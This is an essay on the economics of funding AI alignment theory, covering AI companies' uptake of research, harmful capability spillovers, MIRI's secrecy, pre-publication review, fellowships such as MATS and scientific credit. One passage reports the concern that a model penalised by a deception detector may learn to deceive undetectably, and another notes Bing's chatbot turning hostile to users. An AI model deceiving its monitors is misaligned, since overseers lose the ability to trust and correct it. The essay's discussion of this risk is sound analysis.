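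Suppose a donor has $10 million, enough to pay for ten good results, of which about four would find a user. If the donor instead paid for seven results and spent the other $3 million on making them easier to use, each company's chance of using a given result might rise to 40%, and between six and seven would find a user. These figures are invented, but with so few potential users, a modest improvement in readership can be worth more than a large increase in output.

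Even after one company adopts an alignment result, it matters that the result reaches the other four, because a safety method that only one company uses leaves the others' systems as dangerous as before. Competitors can see what a drugmaker has achieved once its drug is on sale, but they may not be able to see a change in how a company trains its AI.

Some branches of theory need more help than others. Cohen and Levinthal expected companies to develop absorptive capacity as a by-product of their ordinary work when the outside knowledge was close to what they already did. Interpretability theory meets that condition at any company that examines its own models. Agent foundations mostly doesn't, so a company would have to learn it deliberately, and would already need to know something about the subject to see why it should. Aghion and Jaravel note that when absorptive capacity is low enough,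 more outside knowledge may not strengthen the incentive to build that capacity. A donor who doubled the number of papers on agent foundations might therefore not make AI companies any more interested in the subject.

Some new institutes plan to take on part of the work that companies would otherwise do to understand alignment theory. Resolution says that no nonprofit working on alignment theory has yet affected how frontier companies do deep learning, and it wants to change that by putting theorists and engineers in one organisation of 40 to 80 people. The Institute for Responsible Superintelligence (RESI), whose founders include cryptographers, intends to produce working demonstrations in real systems as well as definitions and proofs. A demonstration lets an engineer see what a theorem is for before deciding whether to learn the mathematics. But building a demonstration costs money that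 could have paid for another theorem, and theorists judged only on new theorems have little reason to do it.

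## Can sharing alignment theory do harm as well as good?

A donor who pays to make alignment theory easier to use does so for everyone, including engineers whose job is to make AI more powerful. Understanding how a network learns may help these engineers as much as it helps safety researchers, which could bring dangerous systems sooner. Nelson and Arrow mostly treated spillovers from research as benefits, so larger spillovers strengthened the case for public money. If some spillovers are harmful, a funder has to subtract those harms from the benefits.

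### Subtracting the harm

The most the public should pay for the research is S − H, where S is the benefit to safety and H is the harm from faster or riskier AI, minus the good things faster AI brings, such as new medicines. Both S and H count only effects on people outside the company that does the research.

Suppose a piece of theory costs a company 10 and brings it 4, while S is 20 if the company publishes. The company needs a subsidy of 6 to break even, so the subsidy is worth paying as long as H is no more than 14. Now suppose the company could instead share the result only with safety teams at a few other companies, which would keep 5 of the 20 and cause a tenth of the harm.

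| H if published | Net effect on outsiders if published | Net effect if shared with a few teams | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | +18 | +4.8 | Subsidise the research and publish it |
| 15 | +5 | +3.5 | No subsidy, but publish the result if it already exists |
| 30 | −10 | +2 | No subsidy; share an existing result with a few teams |
| 60 | −40 | −1 | No subsidy; keep an existing result secret |

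In the second row, outsiders gain 5, less than the 6 the research would cost. Once the research is done, that cost no longer matters, and publishing is better than not publishing.

The table holds the company's own gain at 4, but a result that speeds up AI will often be worth more to the company. If the result in the third row brought the company 15, it would do the research without a subsidy. If it then published, everyone together would be 5 worse off (15 − 10 − 10). So the results most likely to do harm are among the least likely to need public money.

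### The dispute over human feedback

Safety researchers have argued about whether reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) did more good than harm. Christiano, who helped invent the method, defended it in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023). More ambitious proposals, such as debate, also train models on expensive human judgements, and before 2017 most of the researchers he talked to thought this impractical. Building RLHF, the simple version, proved them wrong and let people study how the method fails in real systems instead of only arguing about it.

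Christiano thought the harm was small. He wrote that training a model to imitate good answers worked nearly as well as human feedback, and that companies would have adopted human feedback sooner or later. He guessed "wildly" that his work on human feedback and on early language models at OpenAI had sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent between 2017 and 2020, which at three tenths is about four days.

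Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, disagreed in the discussion below *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. He estimated that ChatGPT had done as much for AI as an extra $10 billion of investment, and attributed most of that effect to human feedback. Christiano replied that a free and convenient chat window mattered more. Their views on the size of the effect were closer than they first seemed. Habryka put total AI investment in 2023 at $200 billion to $500 billion, which makes $10 billion an increase of 2% to 5%, and Christiano accepted that. He estimated that powerful AI would have come one to four weeks later if OpenAI had never released ChatGPT. Habryka thought the extra investment did three to five times as much per dollar to hasten powerful AI as other AI investment, and saw a small chance that ChatGPT had made a huge difference to the race between companies.

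A few weeks later, the critics got some evidence from Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which was sometimes hostile to its users. The writer Gwern guessed that it had been trained in other ways but not with human feedback. If so, imitation was a poor substitute for human feedback, though nobody in the discussion knew how Microsoft had trained the chatbot.

Another critic pointed out that if companies would have used human feedback anyway, Christiano's work had done no good either. Christiano answered that doing something sooner matters. That is right, but harm done sooner matters too. The net effect depends on whether safety researchers gained more from having the method early than the companies did, and neither Christiano nor his critics had a way to measure that.

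### When interpretability improves models

Interpretability offers a better-documented case. A Transformer, the usual design for a language model, compares each word with every earlier one, so doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples that part of the work. State space models keep a running summary instead, so doubling the length slightly more than doubles the work, but they were worse at language than Transformers.

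Researchers at Anthropic found that Transformers contain "induction heads", which look for an earlier occurrence of the current word and copy whatever followed it. Fu, Dao and colleagues (2022), in *Hungry Hungry Hippos*, used this finding to work out what state space models lacked. In one test, a model is given "a 2 c 4 b 3 d 1 a" and should answer 2, because 2 followed the first "a". Transformer-style attention got every answer right, while two existing state space models scored 86% and 78%. The same two models scored only 36% and 7% on a related test. Fu and colleagues then designed a new layer, H3, that could store and compare symbols, and it scored almost 100% on both tests.

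H3 also predicted ordinary text better than the two earlier state space models. Its perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts the next word, was 21.0, compared with 24.0 for the better of those two models and 20.6 for a Transformer. A hybrid of H3 and two attention layers reached 19.6, beating the Transformer. But one of the earlier state space models reached 19.8 with the same two attention layers, so the layer inspired by interpretability added little to the hybrid.

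In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Potts (2025) gives H3 as one of several cases in which interpretability has improved models. In another, from 2013, researchers built a better image classifier by visualizing what an existing one responded to. Potts is optimistic about the field, but he wrote in August 2025 that he still had no comparable success story in safety.

*Interpretability Externalities Case Study*, a forum post about H3 and a successor called Hyena, concluded that neither would do much to bring powerful AI closer, but that the danger was no longer only theoretical. One commenter argued that any new understanding will mostly serve capabilities, because more people work on capabilities and the problems there are easier. Another replied that if there are already many ways to make models more capable, one more may add nothing, whereas a first workable way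 to align them could be enormously valuable. Diminishing returns support the reply, provided the new understanding leads to a way of aligning models, and Potts's missing success story is a reason for caution about that.

Interpretability could also make AI riskier without making it arrive sooner. Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI* (2026) proposes using interpretability to control what a model learns from each example. For instance, a model trained on mathematics written in the style of a pirate gets better at mathematics but also starts talking like a pirate. Goodfire wants to split each training update into parts that people can recognise, then keep the mathematics and discard the pirate style. The same technique might let a developer discard a tendency to deceive. Goodfire also expects it to let models learn from fewer examples, which would help anyone building a more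 capable model.

Developers could lose an independent check on a model if they use that check in training. If they penalise the model whenever a detector finds signs of deception, it may learn to deceive in ways the detector misses. *Goodfire and training on interpretability*, a critical LessWrong post, warns that training pressure eventually degrades any interpretability technique, though its author was unsure whether Goodfire's approach escapes the problem. Goodfire suggests using some tools for training and others for testing. It also reports that its method for reducing made-up answers, which runs the detector on a frozen copy of the model, has held up so far. But it acknowledges that tools that share an assumption, such as superposition, may fail together.

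### MIRI's closed research

Because of the possibility of harm, MIRI, the institute behind logical induction, announced in November 2018 that it would keep most new results internal unless it explicitly decided to release them, usually because it expected a specific benefit to safety. Axios, in *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (2018), called this the most extreme reaction it had seen to worries about openness in AI research.

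MIRI's *2018 Update* (2018) illustrated the danger with two pieces of mathematics. Interval arithmetic tracks errors by calculating with ranges. If a number lies between 3.9 and 4.1, for example, its square root lies between 1.97 and 2.03. This makes a calculation more trustworthy but no faster, so a theory of alignment that resembled it would be safe to publish. Probability theory can't recognise a cat in a photograph, but it was central to discovering methods that can. MIRI could not tell which its own work would resemble.

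Secrecy was also meant to help MIRI's researchers think freely. They reported that they shied away from ideas whose consequences they had not yet thought through, and that they thought more freely when everyone in the room had agreed not to share anything outside it. MIRI expected secrecy to bring fewer recruits, less feedback from outsiders and more difficulty raising money.

Two years later, MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020) reported that its main secret project had "largely failed". The project aimed to find a new basis for AI that would be easier to understand and align than today's trained networks. Nate Soares, the director, did not know whether it failed because of the execution, the theory or the difficulty of the problem. Money was not the obstacle, since MIRI received about $6.4 million in 2020, most of it from Open Philanthropy. MIRI also kept publishing some agent foundations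 work, including Cartesian frames, a new framework for describing agents.

MIRI (2024) says it began to retreat from alignment research in late 2020. In 2024 it closed its agent foundations team, as Abram Demski (2024) reported in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* after losing his job there.

Most ambitious research fails, so none of this proves that secrecy caused the failure, but secrecy did make the failure less useful. *A quick list of some problems in AI alignment as a field* says that in some areas nobody outside really knows what MIRI tried or why it didn't work. Arrow's strategy of dropping the weaker approaches works only if researchers can see one another's results. A detailed account of a dead end also seems less dangerous to publish than a success, although even a failed attempt to build a new kind of AI might contain useful ideas.

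### Favouring safety over capability

Many safety researchers conclude that funders should favour work that helps safety more than it helps capability. Suppose safety researchers need ten more years and powerful AI is eight years away, leaving a gap of 24 months. A result that saves the researchers six months and brings powerful AI one month closer cuts the gap to 19 months. One that saves them a year but brings powerful AI 18 months closer widens it to 30 months.

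This arithmetic treats every month as equally useful. Christiano expects most effective safety work to happen late, when researchers can study systems that are close to being dangerous. He also argues that holding back progress now may lead to faster and more abrupt progress later. On his view, losing a month early may do less harm than losing one near the end.

The branches of alignment theory differ in how much they are likely to help capability:

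- In formal verification, a proof that a system obeys a safety rule resembles interval arithmetic, because it adds assurance without making the system any cleverer. Better tools for finding proofs are more double-edged, since developers can use them to train AI at mathematics.
- In interpretability theory, a way to detect lying mainly helps safety, while a general account of how networks learn could help almost any developer. One commenter on the H3 case therefore wanted researchers to concentrate on models' values. Another objected that narrow projects would miss problems that nobody yet knows about.
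- Agent foundations has so far done little for either. MIRI noted that if current methods are already close to producing powerful AI, its theories have little time to influence capabilities. The same lack of time limits what they can do for safety, unless researchers can apply them to today's networks.

A funder can choose work in this way without an exact prediction of its effects. The main objection is that nobody can predict where basic research will lead, a point Nelson made about its benefits and MIRI made about its own ideas. But in the earlier example, the subsidy was worth paying if the harm was no more than 14. If a result has some chance of doing harm of 60 and otherwise does none, the funder only has to judge whether that chance is below about 23%. Most people could make a reasonable guess about that for a proof that a robot arm will stop in time.

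The objection is much stronger if the worst case is very bad. With a possible harm of 6,000, the limit falls to about 0.23%, and nobody can reliably tell a chance of 0.1% from one of 0.5%. Habryka thought there was a small chance that ChatGPT had transformed the race between companies, which raises this difficulty.

### Review before publication

Instead of choosing safe topics, researchers can check each result before releasing it. Even before 2018, MIRI tried to make sure that logical induction wasn't dangerous before releasing it. Resolution, the new nonprofit for alignment theory, plans to publish openly and quickly by default, subject to a review for harmful uses. MIRI's later policy had the opposite default. Goodfire also expects to release a substantial amount of its work on controlling training.

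Reviewers can recommend publication, secrecy, or limited circulation. The commenter who wanted research on models' values also suggested giving some findings only to alignment teams at the leading companies and to a group of trusted outsiders. But those teams work for the companies best placed to use the findings to build more powerful AI.

Restricting a result also means fewer people check it. In 2023, Bilal Chughtai and colleagues explained how small neural networks learn to combine permutations, which are ways of reordering a list. The next year, Dashiell Stander and colleagues published a competing explanation. Both papers passed peer review. If the first paper had stayed inside one company, its staff might have built a safety method on an explanation that outsiders had no chance to dispute.

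Delay reduces the benefit of sharing even if reviewers eventually approve everything. Suppose a group has 100 results, each worth 20 to outsiders, with the benefit spread evenly over the five years before powerful AI arrives. Holding them all for six months loses a tenth of the total benefit, or 200. Stopping a result like the one in the last row of the table saves 40, so reviewers would need to stop five of them to make up for the delay. A one-month review loses only about 33, so stopping one such result would be enough.

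A month may be long enough to spot an obvious recipe for a faster model. MIRI thought that working out where a deeper insight leads could require a very long delay, and that somebody else might discover the insight in the meantime. Reviewers of the research on induction heads would have had to foresee that a university team working on a rival to the Transformer would use the research to find what their own models lacked.

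## Is the main product of public funding knowledge or trained people?

An author can take the knowledge in a paper to a new job even if reviewers hold the paper back. Some science policy researchers think that most of the economic benefit of basic research reaches companies this way. If they are right, a funder of alignment theory should consider the people a grant trains as well as the results it produces.

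### Skills as the return on research

Nelson and Arrow treated the output of research as information, which is costly to produce and cheap to copy. In *What makes basic research economically useful?* (1991), Keith Pavitt complained that economists' growing reliance on market failure had led them to neglect other questions. In *National policies for technical change* (1996), he argued that basic research is useful to the economy mainly because it gives people skills, most of them tacit. For example, a physicist who has spent years getting results from an unreliable instrument may be good at finding faults in a chip factory, even if the factory has no use for the physics.

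Pavitt pointed out that only about 7% of the sources cited in American patents in 1994 were articles in refereed journals. Universities wrote about 70% of such articles, so they supplied about 5% of the cited sources, although they did about 17% of the country's research and development. This is weak evidence by itself, because inventors use a lot of science that they never cite. But Pavitt also noted that many successful British firms had advised their government to let universities concentrate on long-term research and training rather than push them towards more immediately useful work.

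*The economic benefits of publicly funded basic research* (Salter and Martin, 2001) reviewed the evidence, sorted the benefits into six kinds, and concluded that the usual market-failure argument for public funding needed extending to cover them all. Policymakers came to know the message as "talent not technology". *The benefits from publicly funded research* (Martin and Tang, 2007), a later review, reported that many studies had found hiring skilled graduates to be the most important way for firms to benefit from basic research. One of those studies found that scientists who moved to industry mainly brought ways of solving complex problems, not the latest theories. Much of this evidence comes from asking research managers at large firms, who see new recruits every year but may not know where an idea in a product came from.

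Pavitt considered training the most important reason to subsidise basic research. Suppose a company spends $300,000 teaching a mathematician to do research, which makes the mathematician worth an extra $150,000 a year to any employer in the field. A rival can then offer a raise of almost that much. The first company must match the offer or lose the mathematician, and either way it doesn't recover the $300,000.

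The economist Gary Becker argued in the 1960s that trainees can pay for their own training by accepting low wages while they learn, as PhD students roughly do. This works less well if the trainee can't afford years of low pay, or if most of the benefit will go to strangers. For example, a theorist who plans to join a small nonprofit and work on preventing disasters can't count on a high salary later.

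### What companies did when universities trained more scientists

In the 2023 working paper that found companies barely respond to abstract knowledge, Arora and colleagues also examined what companies do respond to. They used data on 3,372 listed American companies from 1980 to 2015 and separated three things universities produce: publications, PhD graduates and patents.

They first used software to decide which graduates were relevant to which company, by comparing summaries of dissertations with summaries of the company's patents. In 2000, for instance, Arifur Rahman finished a dissertation at MIT on the connections inside computer chips. The software matched it to patents held by the chipmaker Lattice, which hired Rahman the following year.

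A simple comparison would be misleading, because a promising new technology makes both universities and companies busier. Arora and colleagues therefore looked for changes in research funding that were unrelated to technology, and found them in the congressional subcommittees that draft federal agencies' budgets. Research budgets tended to be larger when a subcommittee had more Democrats, and smaller when the majority party dominated it, perhaps because a narrow majority has to fund more of the other side's priorities.

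If a change of members raises the Department of Energy's budget but not the National Institutes of Health's, a battery company will find more new PhDs in its field a few years later, but a drug company will not. Comparing many such companies over time shows the effect of the extra graduates. The table gives the effect of a one-standard-deviation increase in each university product.

| | Company patents | Company publications | Eminent scientists employed |
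|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant PhD dissertations | +53% | +22% | +9% |
| Relevant university patents | −51% | −33% | −8% |
| Relevant university publications | no clear effect | no clear effect | very small increase |

One standard deviation is a very large change here. It takes a company from the average to about 2.5 times as many relevant dissertations, or to 2.9 times as many relevant university patents. The table's percentages extend the effect of a small change in a straight line, but the underlying equation has diminishing effects. Applied to the whole change, the equation gives about 38% more company patents for the dissertations and 25% fewer for the university patents. For more ordinary changes, 10% more relevant PhDs led to about 3% more company patents, and 10% more university patents led to about 2.5% fewer company patents.

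University patents could reduce a company's own inventing in two ways. The company might license the university's invention, or a startup might use it to take the company's customers. Licensing should raise the company's market value, while competition should lower it. Arora and colleagues found that companies' market value fell, so competition seems to have had the stronger effect.

University patents hardly affected patenting by companies at the technological frontier, which the study defined as those with the most novel patents each year. Extra PhDs raised patenting at these companies about 1.5 times as much as at other companies. Part of the contrast with other companies comes from the definition, since a company needs many patents to qualify, but publications and the hiring of scientists followed a similar pattern.

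The finding about publications is less secure than the other two. The study matched papers to companies using only 25 broad fields, such as mathematics, which could hide an effect. When Arora and colleagues measured graduates in two other ways, published research did have a small but detectable effect on company patents. Ten percent more relevant papers led to about half a percent more patents.

*Management Science* has since accepted a revised version, as Freeman News' *Research Notes* (2026) announced in April. *The Effect of University Science on Corporate Innovation* keeps the results on graduates and patents but makes a more cautious claim about publications. It reports little direct response to them at the time, on average, with stronger responses in the life sciences and near the technological frontier. Because it looks for a response at the time, the study could miss ideas that took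 as long to reach a product as the cholesterol research behind lovastatin.

### What is left of the public good

Arora and colleagues argue that most companies can use an idea only once it is part of a person or an invention, which turns "non-rival ideas into rival inputs". Competing companies can all read a theorem for free, but they have to outbid one another for a mathematician who understands it, because that person can usually work for only one of them at a time.

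A Marginal Revolution post goes further, arguing that if ideas travel mainly with people, public money for university research could slow growth by drawing scientists away from companies, where they would have helped develop products. According to the post, the 2023 paper provides evidence that the expansion of public science caused the slowdown in productivity.

Arora and colleagues say only that companies' inability to use new ideas may have contributed to the slowdown. They measured what large, established companies did, not what the public gained. If a startup sells a university's invention and an older company patents less as a result, customers may be better off. The researchers estimated that the growth of university patents and PhDs together reduced these companies' patenting by an average of 1.5% a year, and describe the net effect as relatively small. Fieldhouse and Mertens, who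 measured productivity across the whole economy, found large gains from non-defence research.

Science can therefore still be a public good, but far fewer people can use it than can read it. This is a reason to fund research in ways that also train people. Research and training are hard to separate anyway, since PhD students learn to do research by working on unsolved problems with experienced researchers.

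### Where alignment researchers train

Universities don't usually award doctorates in alignment theory. A student of agent foundations may be in a mathematics, computer science or philosophy department, which makes these graduates hard to count. Researchers could adapt the method that matched Rahman with Lattice to compare dissertations with alignment papers instead of patents.

Short fellowships are easier to track, and the best documented is MATS, which pairs newcomers with experienced researchers for 10 to 12 weeks. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) describes how it began. In 2019 Coefficient Giving made a first grant of $250,000 to what was then a side project by students connected with the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative, who wanted a summer programme to prepare software engineers for careers in AI safety. MATS began with a cohort of five fellows and no permanent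 full-time staff.

By early 2026, MATS had trained 446 fellows in four years. About 2,200 people applied for the summer 2026 programme, and MATS made about 120 offers, according to its analysis of the selection process. Theory was one of five tracks. MATS used to stand for "ML Alignment & Theory Scholars", but in the analysis it stands for "Machine Alignment, Transparency & Security".

MATS says that about 80% of its alumni now work in AI safety or security, and that about 10% have co-founded startups. Such figures can be uncertain. In an earlier survey, in 2024, MATS heard from 72 people, or 46% of the alumni of its first four programmes. Of the respondents, 49% were working or interning on alignment or on controlling AI systems, and another 29% were doing alignment research independently, for a total of 78%. The share among all these alumni would be about 36% if none of the non-respondents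 were still in the field, and about 90% if all of them were.

In the survey, only one respondent (1.4%) worked on making AI more capable. Two more alumni chose that answer but replied too late to be included in the statistics. Two of the three were working at Anthropic on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text. The third helped startups intended to improve safety, so even this category is hard to interpret.

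*Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* covers more than 600 current and former fellows from nine programmes, including some in policy and journalism. More than 10% of them later did another fellowship. By a rough estimate, 4.5% worked at frontier AI companies outside teams explicitly devoted to safety. The data relies partly on AI tools and partly on one person's judgement about what counts as safety work.

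None of these figures measures how much difference the training made. People who apply to MATS already want to work on AI safety, and 30% of alumni surveyed in 2024 said they would have come without any stipend. In a 2025 survey, 32 alumni credited MATS with improving their research or technical skills, 30 with strengthening their résumés and 21 with a reference from a mentor. Better skills add to what the field can do, but a better résumé may only decide which of two equally good candidates gets a job.

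MATS could find out more by comparing applicants who narrowly got in with those who narrowly missed. This has become easier because in 2026 MATS began reviewing applications centrally and gave each applicant to its largely experimental "empirical" track a combined score. Until someone does this, the large effects that Arora and colleagues found for PhDs are a poor guide to fellowships, because a PhD student may do research for five or six years and a fellow for about three months.

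Fellowships may have their largest effect through a few unusual people. One alumnus told MATS that the safety organisation Apollo Research would not exist without the programme. Another thought MATS had probably accelerated the research agenda of Timaeus, a group that applies singular learning theory to alignment, by more than a year. People from Timaeus later helped to found Resolution, one of the largest theory organisations in the field, so a grant of $250,000 contributed indirectly to its creation. But Coefficient Giving chose MATS as an example of an early bet that paid off, and other small grants from those years may have achieved nothing.

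### Who benefits when graduates join AI companies?

Coefficient Giving reports that MATS alumni make up a meaningful part of the safety staff at some of the biggest AI companies. One could see this as an intended spillover. Arrow listed employees changing jobs as one of the ways information leaks out of a company. Hiring also brings information in, which helps a donor who wants companies to use alignment research.

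One could also see funding this training as charity for some of the world's richest employers. A MATS fellow in summer 2026 received a $15,000 stipend and $12,000 for computing, plus housing, meals and travel. Coefficient Giving says that safety researchers at big AI companies can earn millions of dollars a year. For someone paid $1 million, the stipend and computing budget together equal about ten days' salary, so the companies could easily pay for the training themselves. They already bear some of the cost, since Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI employ some of the mentors.

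The better description depends on how the companies hire. An extra graduate means more safety research if a company creates a post whenever it finds somebody good enough, but only a wider choice of candidates if the number of safety posts is fixed. The evidence from ordinary companies favours the first case. When more relevant PhDs were available, companies hired more eminent scientists and did more research, instead of getting the same work more cheaply. If the benefit had gone mainly to shareholders, the companies' market value should also have risen, but Arora and colleagues found no clear rise.

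However, that evidence covers all kinds of research, and an AI company decides what its researchers work on. A graduate who moves from safety to pretraining still contributes to the company's research, but a donor who paid for alignment training would not count that as a success.

In alignment theory, the benefit of a theorist joining a company depends heavily on how many theorists it already has. The first person there who understands agent foundations can recognise useful results from outside, which greatly increases the company's absorptive capacity. The tenth will probably spend most of the day on the company's own urgent problems, while the field outside loses a researcher and a possible teacher. Donors therefore have good reason to welcome the first few theorists who join each company, but less reason to welcome later hires.

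### Too few people to teach

A field can have too many beginners and too few experts at the same time, and alignment theory probably does. MATS turns away about 19 of every 20 applicants. One of its alumni had been applying for AI safety jobs for years and had found living on short-term grants too stressful. Resolution says that a shortage of experienced researchers who could help found new organisations is one reason donors don't spend more.

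Resolution admits that it may make this shortage worse by recruiting the same people. It also doesn't currently plan to hire or develop researchers who still need a lot of mentoring, and it acknowledges that this may leave those researchers with fewer opportunities. It says in its announcement that it is talking to other organisations that focus more on training, and that it would like someone to create postdoc-like positions for younger people with their own ideas.

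This is a reasonable choice for one organisation in a hurry, but it could harm the field. Suppose 60 experienced theorists each spend a fifth of their time training one newcomer a year, and half the newcomers become experienced theorists after four years. Now suppose 30 of the 60 join an organisation that does no training.

- The field immediately gains the equivalent of six full-time theorists, because 30 people each have a fifth more time for research.
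- From the end of the fourth year, it gains 15 fewer new experts each year than it otherwise would.

By the end of the fifth year, the extra research time adds up to 30 years of work, while the missing experts would have done only 15. By the end of the sixth, the totals are 36 and 45. Giving up training is therefore a good decision only if the important work has to be finished within about five years. A PhD is an even slower investment, since a student who starts now may not finish until 2031 or 2032.

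More money can't quickly solve this problem because, as Goolsbee's work suggests, much of it may go into higher pay. Funding mentoring might do more, provided the mentors have time. In the 2024 survey, 72% of MATS alumni said mentorship was the most valuable part of the programme or a significant part of its value. The less helpful mentors generally had very little time or less mentoring experience.

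### If AI does the junior work

Resolution wants AI systems to run experiments and do much of the mathematics, while experienced researchers decide which theorems are worth proving, which experiments are worth running and how to define things. Resolution says that people acquire this judgement through long experience and intensive mentoring, and that AI does not yet have it to the same degree as the best researchers. If that remains true, Resolution will depend on researchers with this judgement, but it doesn't plan to train them.

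Automation could also give everyone else less reason to train junior researchers. In an apprenticeship, a junior researcher does useful routine work and an experienced one teaches in return. Suppose the teaching takes $60,000 of an expert's time a year, and the junior's work is worth $80,000 more than the junior is paid, so the employer gains $20,000. If AI becomes able to do the same work for $70,000 less than it was worth before, the junior's work is worth only $10,000 more than the junior's pay, and the employer loses $50,000 a year by taking on a junior.

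The employer might accept that loss to have another expert later, but the expert could then leave for a rival, so each organisation would prefer to hire experts whom somebody else had trained. Pavitt described this problem, but trainees' routine work used to cover much of the cost of training them. Cheaper routine work therefore strengthens the case for donors and governments to pay for training, as long as the field will still need human judgement when the trainees are ready.

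AI might also make training faster. A student who can test ten ideas in the time it once took to test one gets more practice in choosing between ideas. Students can also get comments on a proof from AI without waiting for a supervisor. In its autumn 2026 programme, MATS offered each fellow $8,000 a month for computing, more than the stipend of $5,000 a month. Nobody yet knows whether people who learn this way will develop the same judgement as those who first spent years doing the routine work themselves.

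Resolution argues that new ideas and directions will be especially valuable if AI can do much of the research, and that healthy fields have usually got them through close contact between generations. A donor who agrees could require experienced theorists who receive large grants to take on one trainee, and could provide extra money for the trainee and for the time the theorist needs to teach that person properly.

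## Does scientific credit reward alignment theory done outside universities?

A newly trained theorist needs a job, but few employers can check a proof in agent foundations themselves. Universities solve this problem with priority, the credit scientists give to whoever first makes a finding public. Credit leads to jobs, grants and promotion, so it can reward people for discoveries that nobody can own. But much alignment theory appears on forums, in blog posts and in reports from small nonprofits, where credit may not work the same way.

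### How priority pays

The sociologist Robert Merton argued in *Priorities in Scientific Discovery* (1957) that a scientist's only property in a discovery is recognition for making it, which the scientist earns by publishing it. He thought this explained why scientists with no money at stake fought so bitterly over who was first, as Newton and Leibniz did over calculus.

In *Toward a New Economics of Science* (1994), the economists Partha Dasgupta and Paul David explained why it makes sense to reward only the first person to publish a finding. A university can't tell whether a mathematician who proved nothing this year was lazy or unlucky, so it does better to reward results than effort. If it rewarded everyone who found a result, people could read a published proof and claim they had found it independently. Rewarding only the first to publish prevents this, and it also means nobody can collect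 the reward without disclosing the finding. The National Research Council stresses that science depends on prompt disclosure, which lets other people test a result and combine it with what they already know.

Most people who compete for scientific credit lose. Paula Stephan's *The Economics of Science* (1996) notes that about 6% of publishing scientists write half of all papers. Dasgupta and David pointed out that universities reduce the risk by paying researchers a salary for teaching, however their research turns out. A theorist at a small nonprofit usually has no teaching salary.

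Scott Stern's *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?* (2004) estimated what the freedom to publish is worth to scientists. Stern asked biologists about all their job offers and compared the offers each person received. Comparing salaries across people would be misleading, because the best scientists can get both more money and more freedom. Companies that let their scientists publish offered salaries roughly a fifth to a quarter lower.

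By that estimate, an AI company that would have to pay a theorist $500,000 to work in secret might pay $400,000 or less if it allowed publication. But the biologists may have accepted lower pay because they enjoyed taking part in science or because publications would help them get their next job. A theorist who simply likes sharing ideas may value a blog post as much as a journal article, while one who hopes to return to a university will value the journal article more.

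### Races, secrets and unfashionable problems

Giving credit only to whoever solves a problem first can send too many people to the same problem. Suppose two problems are equally hard, and any team that spends a year on one has a 37% chance of solving it. Solving the fashionable problem earns credit worth 11 years of a team's work. If ten teams enter, each can expect slightly more than one year's worth of credit, so all ten enter and an eleventh stays out. Solving the unfashionable problem earns credit worth only 2 years, so a team working on it alone would expect 0.74 years' worth, and nobody tries. The fashionable problem then has a 99% chance of being solved, and the unfashionable one has no chance. If five teams switched, each problem would have a 90% chance of being solved.

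Giving credit to whoever is first also encourages secrecy before publication, since a researcher who discusses a half-finished proof may lose credit for it to a faster colleague. In 1610 Galileo sent Johannes Kepler an anagram that concealed a discovery about Saturn, and Kepler wrongly decoded it as a message about Mars. Galileo could unscramble the anagram later to prove he had been first.

Checking old results earns much less credit than finding new ones. Heisuke Hironaka won a Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, partly for a 1964 theorem that singular learning theory depends on. *Import AI 478* (Clark, 2026) reported that Resolution has used AI to produce a machine-checked version of the theorem. That version is helping Resolution extend singular learning theory, but Hironaka still gets the credit for discovering the theorem.

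### Referees

The founders of the Alignment Forum, a research site linked to LessWrong, hoped that online discussion would review work faster and more thoroughly than a journal. It is faster, but *An alignment journal features and policies*, a post setting out plans for a new journal, argues that feedback on such forums is very uneven and that all but the most popular work often lacks deep expert review. Universities regard reviewing on forums as informal, so experts usually get no reward for it.

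A post can therefore become popular before anyone has checked it. Readers can upvote a 40-page proof on the day it appears, whereas a journal's referees are supposed to read a proof before it is published.

The new Alignment Journal opened for submissions on 22 October 2026. MacKinlay, Murfet and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Journal*, describe a system that pays referees, credits them for their reviews and publishes a summary of the reviews. The journal also gives referees a bonus for early reviews and accepts preprints in any format. Its website shows the abstracts of papers under review, so authors can make a claim public before the referees decide.

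The journal should suit theory better than most existing outlets do. *An alignment journal coming soon* announced that the journal would initially favour conceptual and theoretical work, and its senior editors include Murfet and Vanessa Kosoy, who works on mathematical theories of agents. The journal may still have no place for some of the earliest and most speculative thinking. One commenter on the announcement wanted room for exploratory investigations that "probably couldn't go in a journal". In agent foundations, the search for the right definition often begins with such work.

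### Citations

Forum work can enter the academic literature. In August 2022, Neel Nanda and Tom Lieberum posted an explanation of how a small neural network learns clock arithmetic, in which 9 + 5 = 2. arXiv, a website where mathematicians and computer scientists share papers before peer review, rejected the post. Nanda, Lieberum and three colleagues developed the work into a conventional paper, which a leading machine-learning conference accepted in 2023. Chughtai and colleagues then built on it in their study of how networks combine permutations. The paper gave academics a familiar kind of source to cite, although the post had already explained the mechanism.

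Academics also cite some posts directly. In a 2023 *Nature* paper, Murray Shanahan and two co-authors cited a LessWrong post that describes language models as simulators of characters. The post's author uses the pseudonym janus, which makes the citation hard to list in a job application.

According to a comment on *Google Scholar is now listing some EA Forum posts*, Google Scholar has listed some posts from the Effective Altruism Forum, apparently because academic articles cite them. But *Citability of LessWrong and the Alignment Forum* said there was no easy way to cite posts from those two sites in academic papers. These examples show that academic articles can cite forum posts, but not how often they do.

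Having few readers may limit the credit that alignment theory receives more than the lack of peer review does. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) began its study of the field with four influential papers, each with more than 1,000 citations. One is the 2017 paper by Christiano and colleagues on human feedback, and the other three are about AI assistants or training models to follow instructions. None is theory, although a study of values was unlikely to choose a paper on a topic like logical induction. Two of them, both from Anthropic, became famous as preprints without appearing in a journal or at a conference. They had a large audience because so many researchers were working on similar models.

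Agent foundations has a much smaller audience. Suppose 50 people work on it and each writes one paper a year. Even if every paper cited the same theorem, the theorem would take 20 years to collect 1,000 citations. If a committee compared its author's citation count with that of someone who worked on chatbots, the difference would reflect the sizes of the two fields more than the merits of the candidates.

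### Hiring committees

University hiring committees look for papers in journals or at major conferences. Workshops often accept alignment research, but *An alignment journal features and policies* notes that they don't provide the formal publications people need for their careers. Even ten respected forum posts may not help a candidate if nobody on the committee reads the forum.

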